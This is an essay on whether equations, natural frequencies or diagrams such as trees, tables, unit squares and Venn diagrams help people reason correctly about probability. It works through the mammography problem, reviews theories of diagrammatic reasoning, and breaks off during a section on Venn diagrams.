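# Diagrams and Algebra in Probabilistic Reasoning: Which Representations Help People Infer Correctly

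## One inference written as an equation, as counts and as a picture

Probabilistic reasoning means drawing conclusions from evidence that leaves some doubt, as a doctor does when reading a test result or a juror does when weighing forensic evidence. Probability theory provides the rules, but the same inference can be written as an equation, a tally of cases or a diagram. All three lead to the same answer if the reasoner makes no mistake.

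Psychologists, mathematics educators and statisticians have argued for more than thirty years about the separate question of whether people make fewer mistakes with one form than with another. Equivalent forms can differ in how easy they are to use. For example, XLVIII and 48 are the same number, but few people would choose to do long division with Roman numerals.

### The mammography problem

Much of the research uses the same exercise, which Neth, Gradwohl and colleagues (2021), in *Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix*, call the "drosophila" of the field, after the fruit fly used in genetics experiments. The exercise comes from Eddy (1982), who examined in *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine* how physicians use mammograms (breast X-rays) when deciding whether to take a biopsy. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, adapted his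 example into the form that later researchers used.

A woman of forty goes to a routine screening. The probability that she has breast cancer is 1%. If she has it, the probability of a positive mammogram is 80%. If she does not, that probability is 9.6%. Her result is positive. What is the probability that she has cancer?

Most people, physicians among them, answer far too high, often between 70% and 80%. The correct answer is about 7.8%.

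The figure of 9.6% comes from clinical data. Brilliant's online lesson *Bayesian Theory in Science and Math* quotes the results that Eddy cited, in which mammography correctly diagnosed 79.2% of 475 malignant lesions and 90.4% of 1,105 benign ones. The other 9.6% of the benign lesions were wrongly diagnosed. Because these data describe lesions rather than healthy women at a screening, the exercise is a poor guide to what a positive mammogram means today. *A New Visualization for Probabilistic Situations Containing Two Binary Events* (Binder, Krauss and Wiesner, 2020) is closer to current practice, with numbers chosen to match a German screening report. Replacing the original figures with 2%, 80% and 10% gives an answer of about 14%.

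### The equation

Let C stand for "has cancer" and T for "tests positive". A marginal probability, such as P(C), which is 1%, concerns one event alone. A joint probability concerns two events together, so P(C and T) is the probability that a woman has cancer and tests positive. A conditional probability concerns one event among only those cases where another holds. P(T | C), read "the probability of T given C", is 80%, and by definition it equals P(C and T) divided by P(C). Two yes-or-no events have sixteen such probabilities: four marginal, four joint and eight conditional. The mammography problem gives three of these, and the solver has to find a fourth.

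The fourth is P(C | T), which is easy to mistake for P(T | C). Both concern women who have cancer and test positive, but P(T | C) is their share of all women with cancer, while P(C | T) is their share of all women who test positive. Eddy thought most physicians who answered 70% to 80% had confused the two.

Bayes' rule connects them. It follows from writing the joint probability in two ways and then dividing by P(T):

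P(C and T) = P(T | C) × P(C) = P(C | T) × P(T)

P(C | T) = P(T | C) × P(C) / P(T)

The problem does not state P(T), but a positive result can come about in only two ways, from a woman with cancer or from a woman without it. Adding the two gives

P(T) = P(T | C) × P(C) + P(T | not C) × P(not C) = 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99 = 0.008 + 0.095 = 0.103

and so P(C | T) = 0.008 / 0.103, or about 7.8%. The 1% at the start is the base rate, the probability of the hypothesis before the new evidence. The 7.8% at the end is the posterior probability, the probability once the reasoner has taken the evidence into account. A positive test has raised the probability of cancer almost eightfold and still left it small, because women without cancer outnumber women with it by 99 to 1, and even a modest error rate among so many produces a great many false alarms.

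### The counts

Now imagine 10,000 women at the screening. One in a hundred has cancer, which makes 100 women, and 80 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, 9.6% test positive, which is about 950 women. Altogether 1,030 women test positive, and 80 of them have cancer. Dividing 80 by 1,030 gives 7.8% again.

Counts of this kind are natural frequencies. They all come from one imagined population, divided into groups that keep their actual sizes. It would also be accurate to report that 800 of every 1,000 women with cancer test positive, and 96 of every 1,000 women without it, but these figures treat the two groups as if they were equally large. Anyone who combined them as 800 out of 896 would wrongly conclude that 89% of women who test positive have cancer. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (2004), in *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts*, describe such figures as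 normalised with respect to the base rate, and do not count them as natural frequencies. A figure such as "1 of 10" is not a natural frequency on its own either. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, stress that it has meaning only in relation to the other counts from the same sample.

With natural frequencies, the reasoner can ignore the base rate after the first step, because the sizes of the groups already reflect it. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage illustrate this with an old physician in a society without writing. In her life she has seen 1,000 people, 10 of whom had a certain disease. Eight of those 10 showed a particular symptom, and so did 95 of the other 990. When a new patient has the symptom, she needs only the 8 and the 95 to work out that the chance of disease is 8 in 103. She doesn't have to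 multiply the base rate by the symptom rate, because the counts she remembers already combine them.

The counts also show the nested sets (part-whole relations) in the problem. The 80 women with cancer and a positive result belong to two larger groups, the 100 with cancer and the 1,030 with a positive result. The probability to be inferred is the proportion of the second group who have cancer.

### Four drawings of the same women

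A tree diagram starts from one point, or node, marked 10,000. Two branches lead down to nodes for 100 women with cancer and 9,900 without. Each of these splits again by test result, giving a bottom row of 80, 20, 950 and 8,950. A teacher can write the probabilities on the branches (1% and 99%, then 80% and 20% on one side, 9.6% and 90.4% on the other) and keep the counts in the nodes. Because the tree splits by cancer before test result, no node stands for all the women who tested positive, as Böcherer-Linder and Eichler (2017) point out in *The Impact of Visualizing Nested Sets*. The reader has to add the 80 and the 950 from different branches. A double tree adds the missing node. Below the bottom row, new branches join the 80 and the 950 at 1,030, and the 20 and the 8,950 at 8,970, and both of these lead to 10,000 again.

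A 2×2 table crosses the two variables and puts the totals in the margins:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 80 | 950 | 1,030 |
| Negative test | 20 | 8,950 | 8,970 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The columns give the test's rates, 80 out of 100 and 950 out of 9,900, and the top row gives the answer. If someone fills the table with probabilities instead, the cells hold joint probabilities, 0.8% and 9.5% in the top row, and the 80% from the problem does not appear. Bruckmaier, Binder and colleagues (2019) observe in *An Eye-Tracking Study of Statistical Reasoning With Tree Diagrams* that whoever completes such a table has therefore done part of the calculation before the reader sees it.

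The unit square turns probabilities into areas. A vertical line divides a square of side 1 into a strip of width 0.01, for women with cancer, and a strip of width 0.99, for the rest. Horizontal lines mark off the lowest 0.80 of the narrow strip and the lowest 0.096 of the wide one, and the two resulting rectangles represent the positive results. Their widths are base rates and their heights are conditional probabilities. Their areas, width times height, are the joint probabilities 0.008 and 0.095. The posterior probability of cancer is the narrow rectangle's area divided by the sum of the two areas. In *Picturing Probability*, Oldford and Cherry (2006) named the diagram the eikosogram, from Greek words for probability and drawing. They want it at the centre of probability teaching.

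A unit square drawn to scale suits the mammography problem badly, because on a square ten centimetres wide the strip for cancer is only one millimetre across. Böcherer-Linder and Eichler illustrate their unit square with a larger base rate of 10% and positive rates of 60% and 20%, which make the posterior 25%.

An icon array is a grid of small figures, one for each woman. Colour marks the women with cancer, and a second sign, such as a border, marks the positive tests. The reader finds the bordered figures and counts how many of them have the cancer colour. The full example needs 10,000 figures. A grid of 1,000 gives nearly the same answer, 8 out of 103, but a grid of 100 is too small because the number of women with both cancer and a positive test would be 0.8.

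Eichler, Böcherer-Linder and Vogel (2020), in *Different Visualizations Cause Different Strategies When Dealing With Bayesian Situations*, sort these drawings by style. Trees and double trees have a branch style, where lines connect a group to its parts. Tables and unit squares have a nested style, where the parts of a group sit next to each other in a row or column. Icon arrays have a frequency style, which shows individual cases that a reader can count.

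### Independence and a second test

Two events are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. In symbols, P(A | B) = P(A), or equivalently P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if learning Y does not change the probability of X for someone who already knows Z.

Suppose that all 10,000 women take a second mammogram with the same rates as the first, and that only whether a woman has cancer affects her chance of a positive result. Whatever their first result, 80% of the women with cancer and 9.6% of the women without it test positive the second time. The two results are therefore independent given cancer status.

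If we don't know whether a woman has cancer, her two test results are not independent. Of all 10,000 women, 10.3% test positive the second time. Of the 1,030 who tested positive the first time, 64 of the 80 with cancer and about 91 of the 950 without it test positive again, which makes 155 women, or 15%. The rate is higher because a first positive result makes cancer more likely, and cancer makes a second positive result more likely. Of the 155 women with two positive results, 64 have cancer, so the posterior probability of cancer rises to about 41%.

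The 41% figure is correct only if that assumption holds. If a harmless cyst caused the first false alarm, it may well cause another. More than 91 of the 950 would then test positive twice, and 41% would be too high. The expert witness Roy Meadow made the same mistake in the case of Sally Clark, who was accused of murdering her two infant sons. His calculation treated two cases of sudden infant death syndrome in one family as independent. Binder and colleagues cite the trial as an example of the serious harm a wrong joint probability can do.

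### Diagrams of quantity and diagrams of dependence

The tree, the table, the unit square and the icon array all show how many or how much. Another family of diagrams leaves the quantities out and shows which variables depend on which. For the two mammograms, such a diagram has a node for cancer, a node for each test result, and an arrow from cancer to each of the tests. It has no arrow between the tests, and that gap expresses their conditional independence. In algebra the same claim reads

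P(C, T₁, T₂) = P(C) × P(T₁ | C) × P(T₂ | C)

where the commas mean "and". A graph used in this way is a Bayes net; if its arrows also stand for direct causes, it is a causal graph.

A tree diagram and a Bayes net can look alike because both consist of nodes and lines, but a node in the tree represents a group of women, while a node in the Bayes net represents a variable. Readers can't get the 7.8% from the Bayes net's three nodes and two arrows alone. In a table of counts for cancer and both tests, they can find the conditional independence only by working out the proportions and comparing them. Evidence that one kind of representation helps people reason is therefore not evidence about the other.

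### Number format, picture and notation

Comparisons between equations and diagrams usually mix several differences. The numbers may be percentages or natural frequencies, the problem may or may not include a picture, and the notation may be symbols such as P(C | T) or ordinary words.

The number format can vary independently of whether a problem is presented with a formula or a picture. In *Effects of visualizing statistical information*, Binder, Krauss and Bruckmaier (2015) wrote six versions of the mammography problem, pairing each number format with a tree, a 2×2 table or no picture. Bayes' rule can also be written for counts, as f(C and T) / f(T), where f is the number of cases, so algebra does not require percentages. Pictures can also represent percentages. One of Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's participants, who had never learned Bayes' rule, worked from percentages by imagining a wooden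 beam. For the mammography problem, he would cut 1% off the right-hand end and keep 80% of that piece, then keep 9.6% of the remaining beam. The right-hand piece's share of the two kept pieces is the posterior. This method uses the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule, without a formula or counts of women.

A formula in percentages and a tree filled with counts differ in number format, notation and the use of a picture, so comparing them cannot show which of the three caused a difference in people's accuracy.

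Gigerenzer and Hoffrage distinguish the number format from what they call the menu, the selection of facts that a problem supplies. The standard menu has the base rate and the two test rates. A short menu gives only the percentage of women who test positive (10.3%) and the percentage who have cancer and test positive (0.8%). The numbers are still percentages, but one division now solves the problem. Saying "1% of women have breast cancer" instead of "the probability is 1%" makes the problem about groups of people but leaves every step of the calculation in place. So if people do better with counts, part of the reason may be that they have fewer steps to carry out.

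### What it means to help

The usual measure is the share of correct answers, which requires a rule for what counts as correct. For the mammography problem, Binder, Krauss and Bruckmaier accept anything from 7% to 8%. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, in their work with doctors, allow a wider error of five percentage points, but they also require the person's notes or an interview to show that the number came from Bayesian reasoning and not a lucky guess.

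Retention and transfer are more demanding measures. Retention is whether people can still solve such problems weeks or months after a lesson. Transfer is whether they can solve kinds of problems they have not practised, such as problems with two tests instead of one, or with no diagram supplied. Supplying a finished tree may raise the number of right answers immediately without improving retention or transfer, while a lesson in drawing trees might improve both without raising the number of right answers immediately.

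A representation can also help people find errors, their own or someone else's. If a student answers "80 out of 100", a teacher can see that she took the wrong group as the whole, which "80%" would hide. An equation worked out in full instead lets a checker test each line, including those where the reasoner assumed that two things were independent.

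## The theoretical arguments for pictures and for symbols

Most arguments for diagrams come from geometry, mechanics and elementary logic, where a drawing and a list of sentences can contain exactly the same facts. These arguments, and the objections to them, apply to the mammography problem with little adjustment.

### The same information at a different cost

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, distinguished two kinds of equivalence that people often confuse. Two representations are informationally equivalent if a reader can infer from each one everything that the other contains. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy from one is also quick and easy from the other. For example, XLVIII and 48 are informationally but not computationally equivalent.

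Speed and ease depend on the reader, so Larkin and Simon built a model of one. Their problem solver keeps a set of if-then rules in memory and works on facts on paper. It searches the paper for facts that fit a rule, recognises the fit, and adds a new fact. Facts written as sentences form a list, which the solver goes through item by item. In a diagram, each fact has a location, and the solver has access to all the facts at a location once it attends to it.

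Their first example has two weights hanging from an arrangement of ropes and three pulleys. The task is to find the ratio of the second weight to the first when nothing moves. Reaching the answer, 5, takes seven inferences. For instance, a rope that carries a weight of 1 has a tension of 1, and a rope has the same tension on both sides of a pulley, so the rope that holds up the pulley carries 1 + 1 = 2. The inferences are the same in both versions, but with the list the solver has to examine 138 items. The first inference alone takes 25, because the rule applies only if the weight hangs from no other rope, and the solver has to go through the whole list to check that. With the diagram, the solver never has to consider more than two neighbouring locations, and its few false starts fail immediately. The diagram also needs no labels because each rope is drawn only once, whereas a text has to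 give a rope a name such as "Rq" so that the reader can tell when two sentences are about the same rope.

The figure of 138 comes from the model, not from timing people, and it assumes that the solver reads the list in order without an index. Waszek (2023), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, objects on these grounds that the method compares each representation together with one way of using it, not the representations themselves. A more efficient way of searching the same sentences would narrow the gap.

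Larkin and Simon thought a second example, from geometry, showed a larger benefit. Two lines cross a pair of parallel lines and intersect each other between them, and one bisects the segment of the other that lies between the parallels. The task is to prove that the resulting triangles are congruent. The problem statement contains no reference to angles or to which segments form the triangles. Anyone who draws the four lines also gets the angles and triangles, and can see which parts correspond. Larkin and Simon treat these perceptual inferences as requiring almost no effort. The remaining geometrical reasoning takes four inferences with or without the drawing.

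Larkin and Simon also looked at what they called artificial diagrams, which show things that, like probabilities and unlike pulleys or triangles, do not exist in space. One example is the economist's graph of supply and demand, with price on one axis and quantity on the other. A fixed tax on each unit moves the supply curve up by the amount of the tax. The reader can see that the new crossing point is higher than the old one, but by less than the tax, and that the quantity sold has fallen. The graph works for the same reason as the pulley drawing, because facts that the reader needs together are in one place.

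By that standard, a 2×2 table suits the mammography question better than an ordinary tree, because it puts all the positive tests in one row. The tree is at least as good for finding how many women with cancer test positive, because a single branch joins those 100 women to the 80 who do. According to the theory, then, whether a table or a tree is better depends on the question.

It also explains why a diagram can be no help. A chess expert has a rule for tracing a column of the board, and so sees an open file, a column with no pieces in the way, where a beginner without the rule sees only separate empty squares. Physics teachers complain that students refuse to draw diagrams, and Larkin and Simon answer that students have little reason to draw one if they have no rules for making inferences from it.

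### Conclusions that come with the drawing

The logicians Barwise and Shimojima (1995), in *Surrogate reasoning*, introduced the term "free ride" for one way a diagram can replace part of the reasoning. Shimojima (2004), in *Inferential and Expressive Capacities of Graphical Representations*, defines a system of diagrams as offering a free ride when expressing certain information in it always expresses a further consequence of that information.

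Suppose that no patient is on both the morning and afternoon lists of a clinic, and that every diabetic patient is on the morning list. An Euler diagram represents sets as closed curves, so the person drawing it makes separate curves for the two lists and puts the curve for diabetic patients inside the morning curve. This also places it outside the afternoon curve, so the diagram shows, without any further drawing, that no diabetic patient is on the afternoon list. A reader who has only the two sentences must infer this.

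Stapleton, Jamnik and Shimojima (2016), in *Effective Representation of Information*, use an example of this form and explain the difference by counting relationships that carry meaning. A sentence about sets usually has one such relationship, and a reader has to take the sentence whole. For example, a reader can't conclude that "every diabetic patient has fasted" from "every diabetic patient on the morning list has fasted". An Euler diagram has many such relationships, and a reader can look at any two of the curves and ignore the rest. They proved that a reader can observe only what is on a list of statements about sets, but can observe in an Euler diagram of the same list all of the infinitely many statements about those sets that follow from it.

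The proof concerns what there is to observe, not how quickly or reliably people observe it. The test also doesn't neatly separate pictures from text. Stapleton, Jamnik and Shimojima's *What Makes an Effective Representation of Information* uses it to group sentences with existential graphs, a system of logic drawn with lines and closed curves, because each graph in the paper's example carries only one meaning.

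Free rides still require effort and care. Stenning and Oberlander (1992), in *Implementing Logics in Diagrams*, point out that much of the inference takes place while someone constructs the diagram, searches it and reads off the result. Someone who carelessly draws the diabetic curve crossing into the afternoon curve will get a false conclusion just as easily as a true one.

In probability, a unit square drawn to scale offers a free ride, because the joint probabilities appear as areas without any multiplication. A reader can see that the low, wide rectangle for false alarms is far larger than the thin one for true positives, which is enough to rule out an answer of 80% but not to arrive at 7.8%. A table of counts offers less of a free ride, because someone who writes 80 and 950 in the top row still has to add them to get the 1,030 in the margin.

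Shimojima lists another property of some diagrams, auto-consistency, which means that they cannot express certain contradictions. For example, a rectangle drawn inside a strip cannot have more area than the strip. In algebra, however, someone can write P(C) = 0.01 on one line and P(C and T) = 0.02 on another, and continue for a page before noticing that these values imply more women with both cancer and a positive test than women with cancer.

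### Following a solution without seeing it

Another argument for pictures comes from the experience of learning probability. A person can agree with every line of a symbolic solution and still not see why the answer is right. She could not have found the solution herself, and she cannot solve the next problem of the same kind.

The proposed remedy is to apply Bayes' rule by cutting and rescaling a drawing. For example, three blobs represent hypotheses with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, and each blob's size matches its probability. A test has several possible results, and one of them, A, has a probability of 50% under the first hypothesis, 10% under the second and 5% under the third. Each blob is divided among the possible results in proportion to their probabilities, so the parts for result A are 15%, 5% and 1% of the whole drawing. When the test gives A, everything else is crossed out.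 The remaining parts total 21% of the drawing, and rescaling that total to 100% gives the three hypotheses new probabilities of about 71%, 24% and 5%.

The same picture shows why P(T | C) and P(C | T) differ. Suppose another result has a probability of 80% under the third hypothesis, 20% under the second and one in six under the first. Its parts of the picture are then 16%, 10% and 5% of the whole, which add up to 31%. If that result comes up, the probability of the third hypothesis is 16/31, only a little over half, even though the result has a probability of 80% under that hypothesis.

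Plain English can sometimes replace a drawing. The Monty Hall puzzle asks whether a game-show contestant should switch doors, and one sentence can explain the answer: in 999 games, a contestant who always stays wins 333 cars, and one who always switches wins the other 666. But that sentence uses counts from a single imagined series of games, so it benefits from natural frequencies as well as ordinary language. The blobs and the counts may well help for the same reason, since both keep the size of each combined case in view and let the reader discard the cases that did not happen.

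People's reports of what helped them understand a problem don't establish which feature actually helped. People can also feel that they see the answer in a drawing that is flawed. If someone draws the three blobs as ovals of the same shape, with widths proportional to 30, 50 and 20, their areas will be in the proportion 9 to 25 to 4. The middle hypothesis then takes up about two thirds of the total area, although its probability is a half.

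### What a drawing has to settle

The philosopher George Berkeley observed in the eighteenth century that a drawn triangle must be equilateral, isosceles or irregular, while the word "triangle" covers all three. Stenning and Oberlander call this property of drawings specificity and centre their theory on it. In the most specific kind of diagram, each drawing fits exactly one state of affairs. Real diagrams usually have conventions, such as a shaded region or a special mark, that let one drawing represent several possibilities. Their abstraction is still limited, because a single drawing may not exist for the set of possibilities a reasoner has in mind.

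Stenning and Oberlander's *A Cognitive Theory of Graphical and Linguistic Reasoning* (1995) proposes that graphics are easier to process because they limit abstraction. A reader with one definite case to examine has less to keep track of than a reader with many. But Stenning and Oberlander also argue that graphics may substantially hinder reasoning when the problem needs an abstraction that the drawing can't supply.

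Under Shimojima's definitions, over-specificity is close to a free ride, since in both cases the person drawing expresses more than she was told. The difference is that the extra information follows from the premises in a free ride, while in over-specificity it does not and she has to choose it. In *Semantic Properties of Diagrams and Their Cognitive Potentials*, Shimojima traces both the help and the harm that diagrams do to the way they carry information.

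Leonhard Euler's circles sometimes require several drawings to represent one set of premises. From "No A is B" and "Some C is A" it follows that some C is not B, but the premises do not fully determine how B and C are related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diagrams* (2001) shows the three drawings Euler needed: one with B and C apart, one with B inside C, and one with the two overlapping. John Venn complained that such diagrams show the actual relation between classes, when we often have only "imperfect knowledge" of it. His own diagrams avoid this problem by starting with circles that overlap in every possible way and shading the regions known to be empty. Charles Peirce later added marks and connecting lines for "some" and "or". Each addition let a single diagram express more but made it harder to read at a glance.

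Probability problems often leave quantities unspecified too. Suppose a clinic knows that 1% of its patients have cancer and 10.3% test positive, but not how much the two groups overlap. In algebra, P(C and T) is an unknown between 0 and 0.01, so P(C | T) lies between 0 and 0.01 / 0.103, or 9.7%. Anyone who draws a unit square for these patients has to choose where to put the horizontal lines. The easiest choice is one straight line across the whole square at a height of 0.103, which makes cancer and the test result independent. A reader who trusts the drawing will conclude that a positive test leaves the probability of cancer at 1%, although the clinic's figures don't establish this.

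A letter can also stand for a number that nobody has fixed. If b is the base rate, then

P(C | T) = 0.80b / (0.80b + 0.096(1 − b))

and this one line covers every population with those two test rates. It also answers questions that no single tree or square can, such as how common cancer would have to be before a positive test made it more likely than not. Setting 0.80b equal to 0.096(1 − b) gives b = 0.107, or just under 11%. A graph of the posterior against the base rate would show the same thing, and it is a picture, but someone needs the formula to plot it.

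### Notation that saves thought

Defenders of symbols argue that good notation reduces mental effort. The philosopher and mathematician Alfred North Whitehead held that it relieves the brain of unnecessary work and "sets it free to concentrate on more advanced problems". Kenneth Iverson, who designed the programming language APL, took up the idea in his 1979 Turing Award lecture. According to Matuschak, in *Iverson, K. E. (1980). Notation as a tool of thought*, Iverson's thesis is that notation increases our mental capacity.

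This is close to what Larkin and Simon say about diagrams. Someone who has learnt to move a term to the other side of an equation doesn't think about why the move is valid, just as someone looking at a triangle doesn't think about where its corners are. Larkin and Simon also argue that a powerful rule of inference saves work in any representation. As with diagrams, the saving depends on understanding the representation. *Language as an intellectual tool* (1991) quotes Whitehead's concession that "nothing is more incomprehensible than symbolism we do not understand".

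Symbols have a clear advantage as the number of variables grows. A tree for cancer and one test ends in four groups. Each further test doubles that number, so a tree for cancer and ten tests ends in 2,048. If the tests are conditionally independent given cancer status, the algebra for ten tests is still a single product, with one factor for the base rate and one for each test.

Symbols also make it possible to check an argument one line at a time. For cancer and two tests, the line

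P(C, T₁, T₂) = P(C) × P(T₁ | C) × P(T₂ | C, T₁)

is true whatever the tests are like. Replacing the last factor with P(T₂ | C) gives a line that is true only if the tests are conditionally independent given cancer. A checker who compares the two lines can see where T₁ disappeared and ask for the reason. In a tree, the person drawing writes 80% on the branch for the second test, and the branch looks the same whether she measured that rate among women who had already tested positive or just copied it from the first test.

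Diagrams, like symbols, can be used rigorously. Logicians have built diagram systems with exact rules for each step, but the trees and squares people draw for probability problems seldom come with such rules.

### Fractions and odds

Notations for the same calculation can differ from one another as much as a table differs from a tree. The usual form of Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability as a fraction, and its denominator, P(T), is the part that takes most work. The odds form does without it. Odds compare the probabilities of two hypotheses, so a base rate of 1% gives odds of 1 to 99 for cancer. To derive the rule, write the fraction form once for "cancer" and once for "no cancer" and divide one by the other. P(T) is in both denominators and cancels:

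P(C | T) / P(not C | T) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(T | C) / P(T | not C)]

The odds after the test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under each hypothesis. For a positive mammogram this ratio is 80 to 9.6, and

1 : 99 × 80 : 9.6 = (1 × 80) : (99 × 9.6) = 80 : 950.4

Dividing 80 by the sum of 80 and 950.4 converts the odds back to a probability, 7.8%. The two numbers match the counts from the 10,000 women, 80 true positives and about 950 false positives. Like natural frequencies, the odds form keeps the two groups separate until the end, and it takes two multiplications.

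The odds form saves more work as evidence accumulates, because the fraction form needs a new denominator each time. A second positive mammogram, conditionally independent of the first given cancer status, multiplies the odds by 80 to 9.6, making them 6,400 to about 9,124, a probability of 41%. A negative third test, with a likelihood ratio of 20 to 90.4, would lower the odds to 128,000 to about 825,000, or 13%. With three hypotheses, the odds have three terms. The blobs of 30%, 50% and 20% become 3 : 5 : 2, result A multiplies them by 50 : 10 : 5, and the product, 150 : 50 : 10, simplifies to 15 : 5 : 1.

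In Larkin and Simon's terms, the fraction and the odds are informationally equivalent but computationally different, though neither is a picture. One drawback of odds is that people who rarely see them have to convert the answer to a probability, and can mistakenly divide 80 by 950 when they read "80 to 950".

### Writing down what a probability depends on

The physicist E. T. Jaynes (2003), in *Probability Theory*, argued that every probability depends on background information and that the notation should include it. He would write the probability of cancer as P(C | I) rather than P(C), where I stands for whatever else the reasoner knows. The probability for a woman of forty at a routine screening differs from the probability for a woman of forty whose doctor has found a lump. Two people who give different figures may therefore have different information rather than disagree.

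The mammography exercise, which takes its 9.6% from benign lesions, shows why the extra letter is useful. Without it, the rate for benign lesions and the rate for healthy women are both written P(T | not C). If the notation includes the background, the first is P(T | not C, benign lesion) and the second is P(T | not C, routine screening), and anyone who substitutes the first for the second can see that the step needs a justification. This works only if the writer explains what I contains, since copying an unexplained I into every term makes the algebra longer without making it clearer.

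Conditional independence was awkward to write for a different reason. Spelled out in full, the claim that X and Y are conditionally independent given Z is a family of equations, one for every combination of values:

P(X = x, Y = y | Z = z) = P(X = x | Z = z) × P(Y = y | Z = z)

In *Conditional Independence in Statistical Theory*, the statistician Philip Dawid (1979) replaced the family with a single expression, X ⊥⊥ Y | Z. For the two mammograms this is T₁ ⊥⊥ T₂ | C. The expression contains no probabilities, so a person can assert it, doubt it or combine it with other such statements before knowing any of the rates. Dawid used it to show that ideas statisticians had treated separately were cases of conditional independence. For example, a summary of the data is sufficient if the full data add no information about an unknown quantity once the summary is known.

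Dawid's symbol for conditional independence expresses the same claim as the missing arrow between the two tests in a Bayes net. An equation full of numbers can satisfy that claim without making it easy to notice, and Larkin and Simon found the same fault in sentences. Dawid corrected it with notation that makes the claim explicit.

Iverson also identified a more general weakness of mathematical notation, which is that a formula's meaning can depend on the topic, the author and the context. Statisticians often write p(x) and p(y) for two different functions, and readers can tell which one is meant only from the letter in the brackets.

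### The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox

A well-known paradox named after the mathematicians Émile Borel and Andrey Kolmogorov arises when a condition seems fully specified but isn't. A point is chosen at random on a globe, so that regions of equal area are equally likely. Someone reports that the point lies on the great circle that runs through both poles along the meridians 0° and 180°. What is the probability that it is within 30° of the equator?

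One answer, based on symmetry, is 1/3. A great circle looks the same all the way round, so arcs of equal length should be equally likely. The parts within 30° of the equator are two 60° arcs, which together make up 120° of the circle's 360°.

Coordinates suggest another. Let φ be latitude and λ longitude. Because circles of latitude shrink towards the poles, a random point has the joint density cos φ / 4π. Longitude by itself has the constant density 1 / 2π. Dividing one by the other gives the density of latitude at a known longitude:

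f(φ | λ) = (cos φ / 4π) / (1 / 2π) = ½ cos φ

The area under this curve between −30° and 30° is sin 30°, so the probability is 1/2. The result is the same for 0° and for 180°, so it holds for the whole circle.

Neither calculation contains a mistake. The problem is that a circle has no area, so the probability of landing exactly on it is zero, and the definition of conditional probability, P(A and B) divided by P(B), gives 0 / 0. To get an answer, the reasoner has to start with a thin region around the circle, work out the probability there, and let the region shrink. The result depends on the region's shape. A band of equal width all the way round gives 1/3. A pair of wedges, containing every point whose longitude is within a small angle of 0° or 180°, gives 1/2, because the wedges are widest at the equator and narrow to nothing at the poles. On the Earth, a one-degree wedge is about 111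 kilometres wide at the equator and about 56 at a latitude of 60°.

Kolmogorov concluded that it makes no sense to condition on a single event of probability zero in isolation. The condition has to be that some variable, such as longitude, took a certain value. Jaynes concluded that the limiting process is part of the information, and that a question that omits it is not yet definite. A surveyor would rarely face the paradox, because measuring longitude to the nearest tenth of a degree already defines the wedge.

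Neither the expression P(A | the point is on the circle) nor a drawing of the circle as a single line shows that anything is missing. Side-by-side drawings of the band and the wedges make the difference plain, but for most readers the density formula does not. Still, this failure of notation is no argument for using only pictures or only symbols, because the reasoner can use either to state what the condition is, and stating it resolves the paradox.

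### What each side predicts

Nine years after Larkin and Simon, Scaife and Rogers argued in *External Cognition* that researchers kept reporting benefits from graphics without knowing which mental processes produced them. Others had already made this complaint about research on pictures in texts, and Scaife and Rogers extended it to graphics in general. The theoretical arguments are useful here because they imply different patterns of success and failure.

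If Larkin and Simon are right about location, a diagram should help most when it puts the numbers needed for the question next to each other. People asked for the probability of cancer given a positive test should do better with a table, a unit square or a double tree than with an ordinary tree, and the difference should shrink or disappear when the question is about the women with cancer. Their account of rules in memory implies that people should gain little from a diagram they have never learnt to read, and more after instruction. A failure to benefit from an unfamiliar diagram, such as a double tree, is therefore evidence against the theory only if it persists after a good lesson.

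Stenning and Oberlander's theory implies that diagrams should cause reasoning errors when the premises leave something open. These errors should be recognisable because people would report as fact a detail that the person drawing had to choose, such as the size of an overlap or an independence that nobody stated.

The arguments for symbols suggest that algebra will become more useful relative to diagrams as problems get larger. A learner who knows the formula should be able to extend it from one test to three, or to an unspecified base rate, while someone who knows only trees should struggle as the branches multiply. People who have learnt odds might do no better than people who have learnt fractions when there is one test, but they should do better when there are several.

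The reply that plain English is enough also leads to a prediction. If people reason better because the numbers are counts, adding a picture to a problem already written in natural frequencies should make little difference. A picture should help with both counts and percentages if the benefit comes from the arrangement on the page.

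## Probability drawn as area: what Venn diagrams and unit squares can show

The layout of a drawing helps a reader only if there is a rule for what it means. An underground map, for example, shows the order of the stations but usually not the distances between them. In a Venn diagram, a reader can rely on which regions exist and which are shaded, but not on their size or shape. In a unit square, every width, height and area is a probability.

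### The case against Venn diagrams

Oldford and Cherry argue that Venn diagrams explain set operations well but probability badly. Shading rules out combinations such as "A and B but not C", so the diagram separates the possible from the impossible, while probability is mostly about how likely the possible combinations are. Venn himself seems to have seen no use for the diagrams in probability, since his book on the subject, *The Logic of Chance*, contains none. The earliest probability textbook in which Oldford and Cherry found them dates from 1950. They attribute the diagrams' later popularity to Kolmogorov's axioms, which treat events as sets.

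Teachers often get round the problem by writing numbers in the regions. Oldford and Cherry regard the result as a lookup table, because the reader still has to calculate to learn anything about how the events are related. They quote a textbook exercise in which Paul has a 0.4 probability of getting a job at a shopping centre, Sarah has a probability of 0.45, and the probability that both get one is 0.1. The student adds the first two numbers, subtracts the third and finds that at least one of them gets a job with probability 0.75. Oldford and Cherry complain that nobody explains where the 0.1 could have come from. The student also has no reason to notice that it implies Sarah's probability is 0.25 if Paul gets a job and about 0.58 if he doesn't.

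### Independent, dependent and mutually exclusive events

Suppose a clinic sees 120 patients in a week, of whom 30 are over sixty, 40 come on Monday, and 10 are in both groups. Being over sixty and coming on Monday are independent, because 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, which equals the proportion in both groups, 10/120.

A Venn diagram of these patients has two overlapping circles in a box, with 10 written in the overlap. If 20 of the over-sixties came on Monday instead of 10, the two events would be dependent, but the circles would look the same.

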